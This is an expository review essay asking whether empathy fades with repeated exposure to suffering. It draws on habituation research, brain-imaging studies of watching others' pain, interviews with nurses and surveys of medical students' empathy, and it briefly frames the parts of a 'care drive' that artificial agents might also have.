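# Does Care Fade With Exposure? Habituation and Compassion Fatigue in People and in Artificial Care Drives

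## How empathy can weaken with exposure: terms and possible causes

Empathy is sharing or registering another's feeling. People who often encounter suffering, such as nurses, doctors and aid workers, commonly say that it moves them less than it once did. Since the late nineteenth century, researchers have studied how responses weaken with repetition, and moral philosophers wrote about the weakening of pity long before that. It helps to ask separately whether a person's response has actually fallen, what made it fall, and whether the person now helps less. The same questions apply to artificial agents that researchers have built with a motive to help others.

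Nurses may become calmer about patients' deaths as they see more of them. In *When cultural values meets professional values*, Tu, Shen and Li (2022) interviewed 28 nurses at two hospitals in Guangzhou, in southern China, about their patients' deaths. One nurse, newly graduated at the time, had gone alone into the room of a patient who had just died with her eyes open. For a month or two, the nurse saw the sight again whenever she fell asleep. Another stayed as far from her first dead patient as she could and left the care of the body to her teacher. On the oncology ward, at least one patient dies in a typical week, and a nurse who sees one death a week will have seen 500 in a little under ten years. Judging from the experienced nurses in the study, one of whom said she "got used to it slowly", that nurse would probably be calm by then.

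A nurse who has become used to death may feel less for the dying, or she may feel as much as ever but be better at her job, be worn out, or have learned not to look. Nurses who never got used to it may also have resigned before anyone could interview them. Much of what the Guangzhou nurses described losing was fear of corpses and of the bad luck that death is supposed to bring, which is different from concern for the patient.

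### Empathy, distress and compassion

Affective empathy is sharing another person's feeling, while cognitive empathy is understanding it without sharing it. In *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, Singer (2025) sets four conditions for affective empathy: the person has a feeling, it resembles the other's, it comes from seeing or imagining the other's state, and the person knows that the other is its source. Without that knowledge, psychologists call the response emotional contagion, as when babies cry because other babies are crying. Singer reports no significant correlation between affective and cognitive abilities across individuals, so a nurse could stop sharing her patients' pain and still recognize it accurately.

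Empathic distress is unpleasant, self-focused upset at another's suffering, which a person can end by helping or by getting away. Compassion is concern for a sufferer together with a wish to help, and it need not involve sharing the pain. *Physical attractiveness and sex as modulatory factors of empathic brain responses*, a 2015 paper on empathy for pain, cites earlier findings that people who feel compassion help more often than people in empathic distress. The eighteenth-century bishop and philosopher Joseph Butler made a similar distinction in his sermon on compassion. He listed three feelings that the sight of distress often stirs: sorrow for the sufferer, some satisfaction at being free of the misery oneself, and the thought that one could be next. He held that only the sorrow is properly compassion.

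Some experimental evidence suggests that distress and compassion can change independently. Singer describes a study in which participants trained first in empathy and then in compassion, and watched videos of people suffering. Negative feeling rose after the empathy training, then returned to its starting level after the compassion training, while positive feeling increased. A nurse may therefore become less distressed without losing anything her patients need.

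Compassion fatigue and compassion fade are easily confused. Compassion fatigue is the exhaustion and reduced concern that people report when their work exposes them to others' suffering. Compassion fade is feeling or giving less as the number of victims rises. Neither term specifies a cause. Drift is a broader term for any lasting change in how strongly an agent responds to need when the need itself has not changed. It excludes temporary changes, such as when a nurse feels numb on Friday but recovers by Monday.

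### Habituation

Habituation is a weakening of response to a repeated stimulus that is not caused by tired senses or muscles, and that recovers after a break or a change of stimulus. *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, an encyclopedia entry, introduces it with the example of a cat that turns its head when a bell rings nearby. With repeated rings, the cat turns less often and less far, until it may not turn at all. If a mouse then runs past, the cat may turn its head again at the next ring. After habituation, recordings from the first relay of the cat's auditory pathway show the same electrical activity as before, so hearing loss does not explain the weaker response.

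Richard Thompson and his colleague W. A. Spencer drew up the standard list of nine characteristics in 1966. Fourteen researchers who worked on many different species met in 2007 to revise it. They altered little, as Rankin, Abrams and colleagues (2009), in *Habituation revisited*, explain, and added a tenth characteristic for habituation that lasts hours, days or weeks. Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019), in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, quote the revised list in full, and five items on it bear most directly on empathy:

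- The response declines with repetition towards a floor, which may be zero. It sometimes rises first.
- If the stimulus stops for a while, the response recovers at least partly. After several rounds of this the decline comes faster.
- A different stimulus, like the mouse, restores the response to the original one. This is dishabituation.
- The decline carries over only partly to new stimuli of the same general sort.
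- Weak stimuli lose their effect quickly. Very intense ones may lose none.

Nurses elsewhere describe experiences that fit the last two items. In *Experiences of NICU Nurses Facing Perinatal Death* (2026), a nurse in newborn intensive care said that the death of a premature baby after six or eight months on the ward is much harder for her than a death after a short stay. A nurse in *Patient death and nurses' coping strategies* (2026), a study from Kenya, said she was traumatized by the death of a child who looked like her own daughter. Both cases were unusual and unusually painful, so they cannot show whether novelty or intensity kept the nurses' feelings from fading.

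The shape of the decline is usually a negative exponential, according to Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation*, a teaching summary of the 1966 list. That means it is steep at first and then flattens. A simple version is

R(n) = R_min + (R_0 − R_min)e^(−kn)

where n is the number of earlier exposures, R_0 is the response to the very first, R_min is the floor, and k sets the speed. Suppose a nurse's distress at her first death is 10 on some scale, her floor is 2, and k is 0.1. Each death then closes about 9.5% of the remaining distance to the floor.

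| Death | n | Distress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 0 | 10.0 |
| 6th | 5 | 6.9 |
| 11th | 10 | 4.9 |
| 21st | 20 | 3.1 |
| 51st | 50 | 2.1 |
| 500th | 499 | 2.0 |

In this invented example, at one death a week, nearly all of the change happens within the first year. If habituation at anything like this speed were the whole explanation, nurses with five and twenty years' practice should respond alike, and a decline that continued steadily over decades would need some other cause. The formula also leaves out rest. If a long holiday brings the nurse's response back up to 6, its level after about seven deaths, then according to the revised list it should fall faster the second time.

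*Analysis of Habituation Learning in Mealworm Pupae* (2021) restates the finding that habituation develops faster and wears off more easily when stimuli are closely spaced. An experiment that shows a painful picture every few seconds may therefore not predict how people respond to a job with one death a week.

Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues use a model that the psychologist Allan Wagner proposed in 1981 to explain why a response can recover with rest and yet start lower the next day than before. The model treats the representation of a stimulus as a large set of elements, each of them inactive, active or refractory (temporarily spent). In their standard simulation, the stimulus activates 80% of the inactive elements. At every later moment, 10% of the active elements turn refractory and 2% of the refractory ones become inactive again. Only inactive elements can respond. If a second stimulus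 comes 32 moments later, many elements are still refractory, and the response peaks at about half its first height. The response recovers with rest because almost all the elements have reset after about 250 moments. Some of the decline lasts because, once the stimulus has occurred often enough in one place, the place itself begins to turn elements refractory before the stimulus arrives.

On this model, a nurse could grow used to death on the ward but not elsewhere. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, review evidence that habituation sometimes stays tied to the place where it formed. This may depend on which response is measured. *The Sometimes Context-Specific Habituation* (2021) cites an experiment in which a change of context affected habituation of people's increased heart rate but not of their startle. One of the Guangzhou nurses, aged 50 and working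 in geriatrics, felt no panic when patients died. When her own father died, she was afraid to enter his room, and for a long time afterwards she felt that someone was following her when she walked back from night shifts. Context could explain this, but a father's death is also a far stronger event than a patient's, and of a different kind.

Repetition can also strengthen a response. Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues point out that repeated exposure to an unpleasant stimulus may condition an emotional reaction to the setting, which adds to the response and hides any habituation. A nurse could therefore dread the ward more each month even if habituation is also occurring.

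### Other causes of an apparent decline

Habituation is only one explanation for the calm nurse. Four others would look much the same in a single interview.

| Cause | What happens | Sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Habituation | Each similar case sets off a weaker response | Feeling returns after a break or with an unfamiliar kind of case; strong cases keep their effect longest |
| Exhaustion | The person has little energy left for anything | The fall extends to family, friends and pleasures; rest helps and novelty does not |
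| Motivated avoidance | The person turns attention or feeling away because feeling it, or helping, is costly | The response rises and falls with the cost, and may be low from the start |
| Expertise | Attention moves from feeling to acting | Feeling falls while skilled help holds steady or improves |
| Artefact | The sample, the amount of coverage or the questionnaire has changed | The fall disappears when researchers follow the same people, with the same questions, at a known level of exposure |

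*Optogenetically induced cellular habituation in non-neuronal cells* (2020) treats reversibility as the condition that separates habituation from fatigue, but recovery after rest is a weak test because an exhausted nurse also improves after two weeks' sleep. Changing the stimulus is a better test. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014) addresses the same problem in animals that stop working for food, which may be full or may have lost interest in the food through repetition. If a new food gets them working again, fullness alone cannot have been the reason they stopped. The equivalent for a nurse would be a move to an unfamiliar ward where the deaths are about as sad as before. Some feeling should return there if the cause was habituation, but not if it was exhaustion.

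Avoidance differs from both because it involves something like a choice, although the person may not notice making it. *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life* (2025) describes empathy in steps: a person notices an opportunity to empathize, decides whether to, and then empathizes to some degree. Someone can be deterred at any of these steps. One Guangzhou nurse recalled that a colleague leaving work with her refused to get into a lift that was carrying a body. The colleague said she did not mind meeting the dead when she was in uniform, but she had already changed to go home. Many of the nurses thought the uniform protected them against evil forces, so the encounter presumably threatened her more without it. Weariness does not explain well why her reaction depended on what she was wearing.

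Measuring only one response can lead researchers to mistake expertise for a general loss of empathy. *Habituation as an adaptive shift in response strategy mediated by neuropeptides* (2017) followed nematode worms while light repeatedly activated a sensory neuron that detects harmful stimuli. The worms kept backing away about as reliably as before, but each retreat started later and was shorter, and they moved forward more between retreats. Timing only the retreats would suggest a fading response, but the researchers concluded that the worms were shifting towards leaving the dangerous place. One of the nurses said that after an unexpected death she would bring suction equipment to similar patients next time. She may well feel less at the bedside than she did as a student, but this preparation makes her next patient safer.

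Average distress can fall in a survey even if no individual's distress has changed, which makes the decline an artefact. Suppose a ward has 100 new nurses, half with a distress score of 8 and half with a score of 4, so that the average is 6. If 30 of the more distressed nurses resign, the average among the remaining 70 is 5.1, although each of them feels the same as before. The Guangzhou study is open to this problem, since Tu and colleagues recruited nurses from working departments and asked some of them to look back over decades. Memory can also distort the results. Most respondents in *Analysis of Nurses' Attitudes toward Patient Death* (2022) still remembered the first patient they lost, and if they remember later deaths less vividly, the decline will look steeper than it was. Outside hospitals, changes in news coverage can also look like fading empathy. When newspapers stop covering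 a famine, readers may give less simply because they hear less about it.

These causes can occur together. A tired nurse has more reason to avoid feeling empathy, and an expert nurse has usually had enough exposure to habituate.

### The parts of a care drive

A care drive is a built-in motive that makes another's need bad, or another's welfare good, for the agent itself. It has four parts. For example, a nurse first detects a need when she notices that her patient's breathing has changed. Second, this sets off the drive, so that the patient's trouble now troubles her. Third, over months she has learned through the drive to value whatever relieved such trouble before and to dislike the sounds that precede it. Fourth, she acts by clearing the airway.

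One part of a response can weaken while others persist. A cat that has stopped turning its head at the sound of a bell still hears it. Features of a single action can also habituate differently. *Habituation learning* (Köcher and Straumann, 2025) reviews work on zebrafish larvae, which make a sharp escape turn when the light suddenly drops. Melatonin speeds up the decline in how often the larvae turn but has little effect on how far a turn carries them. Blocking one type of dopamine receptor strengthens habituation in the timing of the turn but weakens it in the size. A single measure therefore can't represent the larvae's whole response, and there is little reason to expect one to represent a nurse's.

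Losses early in the chain can mislead in the opposite direction, by making an intact drive to care look weak. A nurse who avoids looking at a patient in pain will show no concern and give no help, but if she has to look, she may respond as strongly as she did on her first day.

The best-known argument that feeling can fall while helping grows comes from Butler's *The Analogy of Religion* (1736). Butler observed that passive impressions weaken with repetition, so that familiarity with danger lessens fear and familiarity with distress lessens pity, while practical habits strengthen as people act on them. It follows that someone who seeks out and relieves the distressed will be less and less affected by their misery but will become readier to help them. This applies only if the person acts. Butler thought that merely contemplating fine ideas of virtue could harden a person, because the impressions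 fade and no habit forms to replace them. He relied on common experience and took no measurements, but his claim is testable because it implies that people who meet suffering and can do something about it should fare differently from people who only watch.

Learned values can also weaken when the rewards that maintain them lose their effect. Lloyd and colleagues argue that rewards habituate, some much faster than others. Animals that work to switch on a light lose interest within a session, but food stays rewarding far longer. They group smiles and praise with the light, as mild sensory and social rewards of the kind that guide most daily behaviour. If a patient's smile is what rewards a nurse for an extra visit, the visits could become rarer even though she sees the need and is still troubled by it.

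Values may also persist after the drive through which they were learned has weakened. A nurse who long ago learned to treat pain promptly can keep doing so with very little feeling, and on a familiar ward nobody would notice a difference. The loss would show when a patient had a need for which she had no routine, because she would then have to learn one while her drive was weak.

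## One session of watching pain in a brain scanner

In a laboratory, researchers can follow the same people from the first exposure to the last and measure feeling and judgement separately. *Neural Correlates of Empathy with Pain Show Habituation Effects* (Preis, Kröner-Herwig and colleagues, 2015) reports a study of 62 students in Göttingen, Germany, who looked at pictures of other people's hands for about 45 minutes in a brain scanner. Activity in several brain regions fell during the session, but the students' judgements of how much the hands hurt barely changed.

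### The pictures and the subtraction

The scans came from an earlier experiment on 64 students, which Preis, Schmidt-Samoa and colleagues described in *The effects of prior pain experience on neural correlates of empathy*. For the new analysis, the researchers dropped two students whose scans were incomplete. Before the scan, a motor lowered a small plunger onto each student's left forefinger. It pressed painfully on half of them and only touched the skin of the other half.

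In the scanner, the students saw photographs of the left hands of 16 people. Half of the photographs showed the same plunger pressing on the forefinger, and the other half were the same pictures without the plunger. The researchers asked the students to imagine how each person felt and then rate that person's pain from 0 to 10. Each picture stayed on screen for four seconds. The 128 trials were split into four runs of 32, and each run lasted a little over ten minutes.

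The scanner tracked blood oxygen, an indirect sign of activity in nearby brain cells. This signal could fall over 45 minutes just because students grew bored or sleepy, or got used to seeing hands. To remove these effects, Preis and colleagues took each student's response to the pain pictures in each run and subtracted the response to the neutral ones. They then fitted a straight line through the four differences. The invented numbers below show how this works.

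| Run | Pain pictures | Neutral pictures | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The line through the differences has a slope of −1 per run. If sleepiness had lowered both responses by the same amount, the difference would have stayed at 5 and the slope would have been zero. The researchers calculated a slope like this for every student at every point in the brain and looked for places where the average slope was reliably above or below zero.

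Habituation is usually steep at first and then flattens, so a straight line describes it only crudely, and Preis and colleagues concede that it is almost certainly not the best fit. Much of the decline may have happened within the first ten minutes, and an average over the whole run would not show it.

### Brain activity and ratings

Brain activity fell in every region where it changed reliably during the session. These regions included the insula on both sides of the brain, a fold of cortex that is active both when people are in pain and when they see others in pain. Activity also fell in the middle and rear of the cingulate cortex, an area involved in planning movement, parts of the frontal and parietal cortex, and the cerebellum.

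The students' ratings fell by an average of 0.08 points per run, or about a quarter of a point over the session. The average rating was about 3.3. If there were no true trend, chance would produce a slope at least this far from zero about one time in nine (p = .11). The students varied enough that a true fall of half a point would also fit the data, so the lack of a reliable fall does not show that the ratings stayed constant.

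The ratings may have held up partly because they required little feeling. A student who has decided that the plunger hurts about 3 out of 10 can repeat that answer all session without imagining anything. Preis and colleagues give much the same explanation, and suggest that the ratings might have fallen if students had rated how unpleasant the pain was instead of how intense it was. Similarly, a nurse who no longer winces at a wound could still write down the right pain score.

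The split between brain and judgement also holds only on average. Students whose ratings fell more tended to show a steeper decline in response in a region covering part of the right insula and the neighbouring temporal lobe (r = .45). The researchers found this region by searching the whole brain for a correlation, a method that tends to exaggerate the correlation's size. Still, the result suggests that some students' judgement declined along with their brain response.

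It is less clear that the fading activity reflected empathy. A pooled analysis of 32 brain-imaging studies places the core response to others' pain at the front of the insula and in the front half of the midcingulate cortex. The insula and cingulate areas where activity faded in Göttingen lay further back and did not overlap with that core, although the left insula area matched a region from a broader analysis of 40 studies of empathy. Preis and colleagues point out that most studies average activity over a whole session, which could easily hide a region that responds strongly and then fades. That is plausible, but the rear midcingulate also helps to orient the body towards a stimulus, and the researchers allow that its activity may simply drop once the orienting is done.

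People's brain responses to their own pain can fade in regions more commonly associated with pain. *Give me a pain that I am used to* reports an experiment in which participants received painful stimulation over four runs. Activity in the front of the insula and the front of the midcingulate fell from the first run to the last. The decline from watching pain therefore only partly resembles the decline from feeling it.

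Before the scan, the students filled in a questionnaire about their usual reactions to other people. Those who reported more personal distress, meaning anxiety and discomfort at others' troubles, showed less decline in the left insula (r = .44). So did those who readily identified with fictional characters. Scores for empathic concern, the part of the questionnaire closest to compassion, had no significant relation to the decline anywhere in the brain. A response that persists may therefore reflect a person's own upset more than concern for the sufferer. If so, its fading need not harm the sufferer.

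### When judgement shifts too

Judgements do change when people see intense pain before judging other cases. Grégoire, Coll and colleagues (2016), in *Repeated exposure to others' pain reduces vicarious pain intensity estimation*, showed one group short clips of patients grimacing during shoulder exercises. A control group saw the same patients exercising their healthy shoulder. After each clip, everyone rated the pain in a still picture of a different patient's face. Grégoire's doctoral thesis, *Corrélats comportementaux et neuronaux de l'exposition répétée à la douleur d'autrui* (2016), reports that the 14 people who had watched intense pain rated the pained faces 47 out of 100 on average, while the 14 controls rated them 59.

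The researchers then repeated the experiment with actors in the clips and added a group who watched expressions of fear. Among the 50 people they analysed, the pain group again gave lower ratings than the controls. The fear group did not differ reliably from either other group, so it is unclear whether the effect depends on seeing pain or would follow any intense, unpleasant expression.

In *Repeated exposure to vicarious pain alters electrocortical processing of pain expressions*, Coll, Grégoire and colleagues (2016) tested quicker judgements while recording electrical activity from the scalp. *La perception de la douleur d'autrui chez les professionnels de la santé* (Coll, 2016) reports that 40 adults each completed 200 trials. At the start of every trial, one group watched a patient in intense pain for ten seconds, while the other watched the same patient showing no pain. A different patient's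 face then appeared for a third of a second, and participants judged whether that patient was in pain. Over the session, the exposed group watched more than half an hour of intense pain.

| | Exposed to pain | Controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Said "pain" when the face showed moderate pain | 73% | 80% |
| Said "pain" when the face showed none | 6% | 8% |
| Extra brain response to pained faces | 0.9 microvolts | 1.7 microvolts |

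The exposed group could tell pained faces from neutral ones about as well as the controls, but they needed stronger signs before calling an expression painful. The brain response in the last row is the late positive potential, a wave that is larger for emotionally striking pictures. Coll measured it from 0.4 to 0.6 seconds after the face appeared. The extra response to pain was about half as large in the exposed group as in the controls. An earlier wave, which reflects face processing, did not reliably change. In terms of the care drive, the exposed participants still detected the need but seem to have found it less important.

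Neither experiment necessarily shows habituation, since a moderate grimace may look mild by contrast with a string of severe ones. Grégoire and colleagues also consider that exposure may have changed how people used the rating scale. Contrast could explain why judgement shifted here but not in Göttingen, where the pain was much the same from the first picture to the last. It would still matter in a hospital, where a nurse who has come straight from a burns patient may underrate the pain of the next patient's broken wrist.

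A later experiment in Grégoire's thesis raises a problem with subtracting the response to neutral faces from the response to pained ones. Thirty more adults went through nearly the same procedure in a scanner. As before, those exposed to pain gave lower ratings, 31 against 44. They had less activity in the insula on both sides when they saw pained faces, but also less in the left insula when they saw neutral faces. After the subtraction, the groups no longer differed in the insula, and the exposed group had more activity in a part of the cingulate where Grégoire had predicted less. Subtraction can therefore hide a real loss of response if the loss extends to neutral faces, or create an apparent loss if the response to neutral pictures rises. Activity in the insula or cingulate also did not predict the ratings in either group.

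Ratings can also change for reasons other than repetition. De Lillo, Korpal and colleagues (2026), in *A causal and dissociable role for the right inferior frontal gyrus*, had 52 young adults rate pictures of physical pain and of social pain, such as rejection or humiliation, while a weak current stimulated one of two brain regions. Stimulating the right inferior frontal gyrus, which lies next to the front of the insula, raised ratings of physical pain and lowered ratings of social pain. The effect on the physical pictures was not specific to painful ones, so the researchers suspect that the current may have heightened attention rather than empathy. A change in ratings alone therefore does not show that empathy has changed.

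### Was it habituation?

Preis and colleagues call the decline in brain activity habituation. Tired eyes are an unlikely cause, because the neutral pictures were nearly identical to the painful ones. But a habituated response should also recover after a break or a change of stimulus, and the researchers tested neither. The students had no fifth run after a long rest, and every pain picture showed the same device on the same finger. The researchers could have tested a change of stimulus simply by showing a few pictures of burned feet and then returning to the hands.

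The experiment did test another property of habituation, that weak stimuli lose their effect sooner. In the front of the insula and midcingulate, students who had felt the plunger themselves responded less to the pain pictures than students who had not. The researchers therefore expected this group's response to fade faster, but in the regions usually linked to empathy for pain it faded at about the same rate. This is mild evidence against habituation, though a weaker response is not quite the same as a weaker stimulus.

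According to the review *Habituation to pain*, researchers still disagree about whether falling brain activity in a scanner should count as habituation. Researchers in other areas of brain imaging call a similar decline repetition suppression, and nobody has systematically worked out how the two differ.

Disengagement could produce the same result. Only the pain pictures gave the students any pain to imagine, so a student who stopped imagining it halfway through would lose more of the response to those pictures than to the neutral ones. Subtracting the neutral response can't remove this effect, and the ratings would not reveal it if the student was answering from memory. Attention does seem to affect how responses change with repetition. Meng, Li and Shen (2020), in *Altered neuronal habituation to hearing others’ pain in adults with autistic traits*, played recordings of voices three times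 in a row to 40 people. One brain wave was weaker by the second playing, for neutral voices as well as pained ones. People with many autistic traits differed from people with few in how this response to pain changed with repetition, but only when they listened without a task. The difference disappeared when they had to judge the speaker's pain or gender.

The students in the scanner could not help the people in the photographs. Preis and colleagues suggest that a strong first response might prompt someone to help, and that its fading would save effort when help is impossible. They could have tested this by letting half of the students press a button to lift the plunger. If Butler was right, those students too would have felt less as the session went on, but they would have pressed the button more and more quickly. None of these experiments measured helping, so we can't tell from them whether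 it would have fallen.

### From 45 minutes to a career

A short session has some advantages over a survey of experienced nurses. None of the Göttingen participants had spent years on a ward or become worn out by the work. The analysis also followed the same 62 people throughout, so the decline can't be due to the most sensitive ones leaving. A response to others' pain can therefore weaken within an hour without burnout or professional training.

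The exposure was brief, however. If half of the trials showed pain, as half of the photographs did, each student saw 64 pain pictures for just over four minutes in total. A nurse who sees one death a week would take about 15 months to see 64. Habituation develops faster and wears off more easily when stimuli are closely spaced, so the slope measured in the scanner can't be extended to her career.

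The pain was also mild and anonymous. Students who had felt the plunger rated it at about 3.5 out of 10, and the photographs showed no faces. A nurse sees patients' faces and hears them speak, and she may have known them for months. Very intense stimuli may not lose their effect at all, so a fading response to pictures of a sore finger is weak evidence that the response to a dying child would fade.

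The change would also have to last to count as drift. The researchers could have tested this by scanning the students again a week later. If the response had returned to its original level, weekly exposure might leave no trace even after years. If it had started lower than in the first session, that would suggest that small losses can build up.

Studies of clinicians cover years of exposure, which a single session cannot, but clinicians also differ from students in many other ways. Physicians who practise acupuncture, for instance, have trained with needles as well as seen them inserted. *Healthcare experience affects pain-specific responses to others' suffering in the anterior insula* (2023) describes the meaning of clinicians' weaker insula responses as still under debate.

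## Medical training and clinicians' responses to pain

Medical students usually begin with little experience of serious illness and see a great deal of it within a few years, so researchers can survey the same people before and after. *The devil is in the third year* (Hojat, Vergare and colleagues, 2009) followed 456 students at Jefferson Medical College in Philadelphia, who completed an empathy questionnaire on orientation day and at the end of each year. Average scores barely changed for two years, dropped in the third and stayed lower until graduation. The declines were similar for men and women, and for students heading into different specialties. Students at traditional American medical schools begin regular work with patients in the third year, so the drop coincided with an increase in their exposure to suffering.

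Only 121 of the 456 students identified themselves on all five questionnaires, but their scores changed in much the same way as those of the other 335, so dropouts can't explain the decline.

### What the Jefferson scale asks

The questionnaire was the Jefferson Scale of Physician Empathy, which Hojat's group had developed. Students rate their agreement with 20 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so totals run from 20 to 140. Ten statements concern taking the patient's perspective, eight concern compassionate care and two concern standing in the patient's shoes (Díez, Rodríguez-Díez and colleagues, 2025, *Increase in self-reported empathy during medical school training*). Hojat regards empathy in medicine as mainly cognitive. He defines it as understanding patients, being able to communicate that understanding, and intending to help (quoted in Herber-Valdez, Blow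 and colleagues, 2023, *The integrated curriculum and student empathy*).

The scale therefore measures students' attitudes to empathy more than their feelings at the bedside. A student's score may fall because she has come to think patients' feelings matter less to treatment than she was taught, even if suffering upsets her as much as ever. A student who has habituated completely may keep a high score because she still believes doctors should try to understand their patients.

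### How large is the decline?

Two reviews reached opposite conclusions about the wider research. *Empathy Decline and Its Reasons* (Neumann, Edelhäuser and colleagues, 2011) covered 11 studies of medical students and seven of residents (qualified doctors training in a specialty). Nine of the student studies and all seven resident studies reported a significant decline in empathy. The decline usually came when trainees began working with patients, and distressed trainees tended to report less empathy.

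Neumann and colleagues suggest that trainees may identify too closely with sick and dying patients, become distressed themselves, and then protect themselves by dehumanizing the patients. That would be motivated avoidance rather than habituation. But when students reach the wards, they also start to work long hours, sleep too little, see less of their families and sometimes face humiliation or harassment from senior doctors. Exhaustion therefore fits the timing of the drop about as well as exposure to suffering does.

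A year earlier, Colliver, Conlee and colleagues (2010) had re-examined 11 studies in *Reports of the Decline of Empathy During Medical Education Are Greatly Exaggerated* and found very little decline. They objected that adding up the answers to 20 statements makes a small change look large. When they converted the totals to the average answer per statement, the typical fall was 0.2 points, on scales with five, seven or nine points. Individual studies ranged from a rise of 0.1 to a fall of 0.5.

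On the Jefferson scale, a fall of 0.2 points per statement lowers the total by 4 points. Students' totals usually have a standard deviation of about 12, so this fall would move a student from the middle of her class to about the 37th percentile. The change is modest, but larger than "0.2 points" suggests.

Colliver and colleagues doubted that even this much of a decline was real. In the four studies with the relevant figures, the response rate dropped by about 26 percentage points between the first and last stages of training. The more empathic trainees may have stopped answering, perhaps because they saw no need to repeat themselves. But this would explain the whole decline only if they had scored much higher than those who kept answering. Suppose 80 out of 100 students answer at first, 54 answer at the end, and nobody's score changes. For the average to fall by 4 points, the 26 who stopped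 must have scored about 12 points, or one standard deviation, higher than the 54 who continued. Colliver and colleagues acknowledge that burned-out, less empathic trainees may instead be the ones who stop answering, in which case the surveys would understate the decline.

Their doubts about the questionnaires are harder to answer. In all 11 studies, trainees rated themselves, and Colliver and colleagues knew of no research checking these ratings against patients' impressions. A trainee might report less empathy because she feels unready for her new responsibilities, or guilty about her lack of sympathy for smokers. Scores from different questionnaires also match poorly. Among 193 medical students, Jefferson scores correlated only .41 with empathic concern scores on the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a general questionnaire about people's reactions to others. Variation in one score therefore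 accounted for about a sixth of the variation in the other.

Later research has not found a consistent decline in medical students' empathy. *Revisiting the trajectory of medical students' empathy* (Andersen, Johansen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 studies published between 2010 and 2019. In 14 of them, empathy was significantly lower among students further into their training, while the other 16 found higher, mixed or unchanged levels. Most of the studies are weak evidence of how an individual student's empathy changes, since 24 of the 30 compared different students in different years of the course. Even when empathy declines, the change can be negligible, as Physician's Weekly (2020) reports of American students of osteopathic medicine.

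Country may explain some of the disagreement. Carrard, Bourquin and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectories of medical students' empathy nowadays*, cite a review in which American studies mostly showed small decreases in empathy and East Asian studies mostly showed small increases. The East Asian studies that Andersen and colleagues list are less uniform. In one Chinese programme, first-year students had the lowest scores and fourth-year students the highest, which fits the pattern. But in another, eight-year Chinese programme, seventh-year students averaged 99.5 on the Jefferson scale, compared with 107.6 for first-year students. In a national survey of 5,521 Korean students, those in higher years also scored lower.

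The choice of questionnaire seems to matter at least as much. Carrard and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found significant changes in empathy only in studies using the Jefferson scale. They also describe a study in which students' Jefferson scores fell while their scores on another empathy questionnaire rose and they became better at recognizing other people's emotions. At least some of the reported decline may therefore be a change in students' views about the role of empathy in medicine.

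### Recent studies that followed students

Herber-Valdez and colleagues gave the Jefferson scale to 493 students in six successive classes at a medical school in El Paso, Texas. Students there meet patients from the first week of the course instead of waiting until the third year. Their average score was 110.3 at entry and 112.4 at graduation. Three classes finished significantly higher than they had started, and the other three showed no significant change. The overall average hides large differences between classes:

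| Class | Start of year 1 | Start of year 2 | Start of year 3 | Start of year 4 | Graduation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 109.9 | 112.9 | 101.0 | 98.4 | 106.8 |
| 2016 | 101.7 | 105.8 | 114.1 | 114.8 | 113.9 |
| 2018 | 113.2 | 109.6 | 113.0 | 108.9 | 111.7 |
| All six | 110.3 | 109.5 | 110.9 | 109.9 | 112.4 |

The class of 2014's average score had fallen by more than 11 points by the start of its fourth year, and a study that ended then would have seemed to strongly support Hojat. The average had recovered most of that loss by graduation, although only 32 of the original 53 students responded then. The class of 2016 started unusually low and gained 12 points. The highest and lowest class averages at entry were almost 15 points apart, far more than the disputed 4-point decline. A researcher who follows only one or two classes could easily mistake a peculiarity of those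 students for an effect of training.

Herber-Valdez and colleagues had no comparison group that met patients later, so they can't tell whether early contact protected their students. Still, the students' scores were no lower after four years of contact with patients.

*Longitudinal trajectories of empathy among chinese medical students* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the steepest recent decline. Li and colleagues surveyed students at Fudan University in Shanghai every year from 2019 to 2023 and analysed 266 questionnaires from the 104 who answered at least twice. Fifth-year students scored 11.57 points lower on the Jefferson scale than first-year students, while scores on the Interpersonal Reactivity Index stayed level. Li and colleagues conclude that empathy in the clinic fell while the students' general disposition to empathize did not.

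However, the 11.57 points come from a statistical model that holds age constant, and real students get older as they advance. In the same model, students aged 20 to 22 scored 5.65 points higher than those aged 19 or under, and students aged 23 to 25 scored 12.27 points higher. Adding the two effects gives a rough prediction for an actual student:

| | Enters at 18, fifth year at 22 | Enters at 19, fifth year at 23 |
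| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of reaching fifth year | −11.57 | −11.57 |
| Effect of being older | +5.65 | +12.27 |
| Predicted change | −5.92 | +0.70 |

A student who enters at 18 should therefore lose about half as much as the headline figure, and one who enters at 19 should lose nothing. With only 104 students, the model probably can't separate age from year of study well, and both effects may be exaggerated. Exposure to patients also poorly explains the timing of the decline. With age held constant, scores had already fallen by about 6 points in the third year, though students spend the first half of that year on basic medical science.

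Carrard and colleagues ran the largest of the recent studies, with 1,667 students in Lausanne, Switzerland, who completed 3,224 questionnaires between 2021 and 2023. None of their five measures fell over the six-year course.

| What was measured | Change during the course |
| --- | --- |
| Attitudes to empathy with patients (Jefferson scale) | Rose until the fourth year, then stayed level |
| Understanding others' feelings | Rose between the second and third years, then stayed level |
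| Sharing others' feelings | Rose between the second and third years, then stayed level |
| Adjusting one's behaviour to the social situation | No change |
| Recognizing emotions in 42 video clips | Rose until the fifth year |

The increases were small, especially for understanding and sharing feelings. The average student completed only about two questionnaires, so the six-year curves are based partly on comparisons between different people. The video test is the most convincing of the five because students could not improve their scores by describing themselves more generously. Practice does not seem to explain the improvement, since students in later years did better even among those who took the test only once.

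Scores on the first three measures levelled off around the time students began clinical work. Carrard and colleagues take this as a sign that empathy withstood the difficulties of the wards. Alternatively, the school's communication teaching may have kept raising scores while ward work lowered them by about the same amount. Studying a school that taught communication but delayed contact with patients would help separate these two effects.

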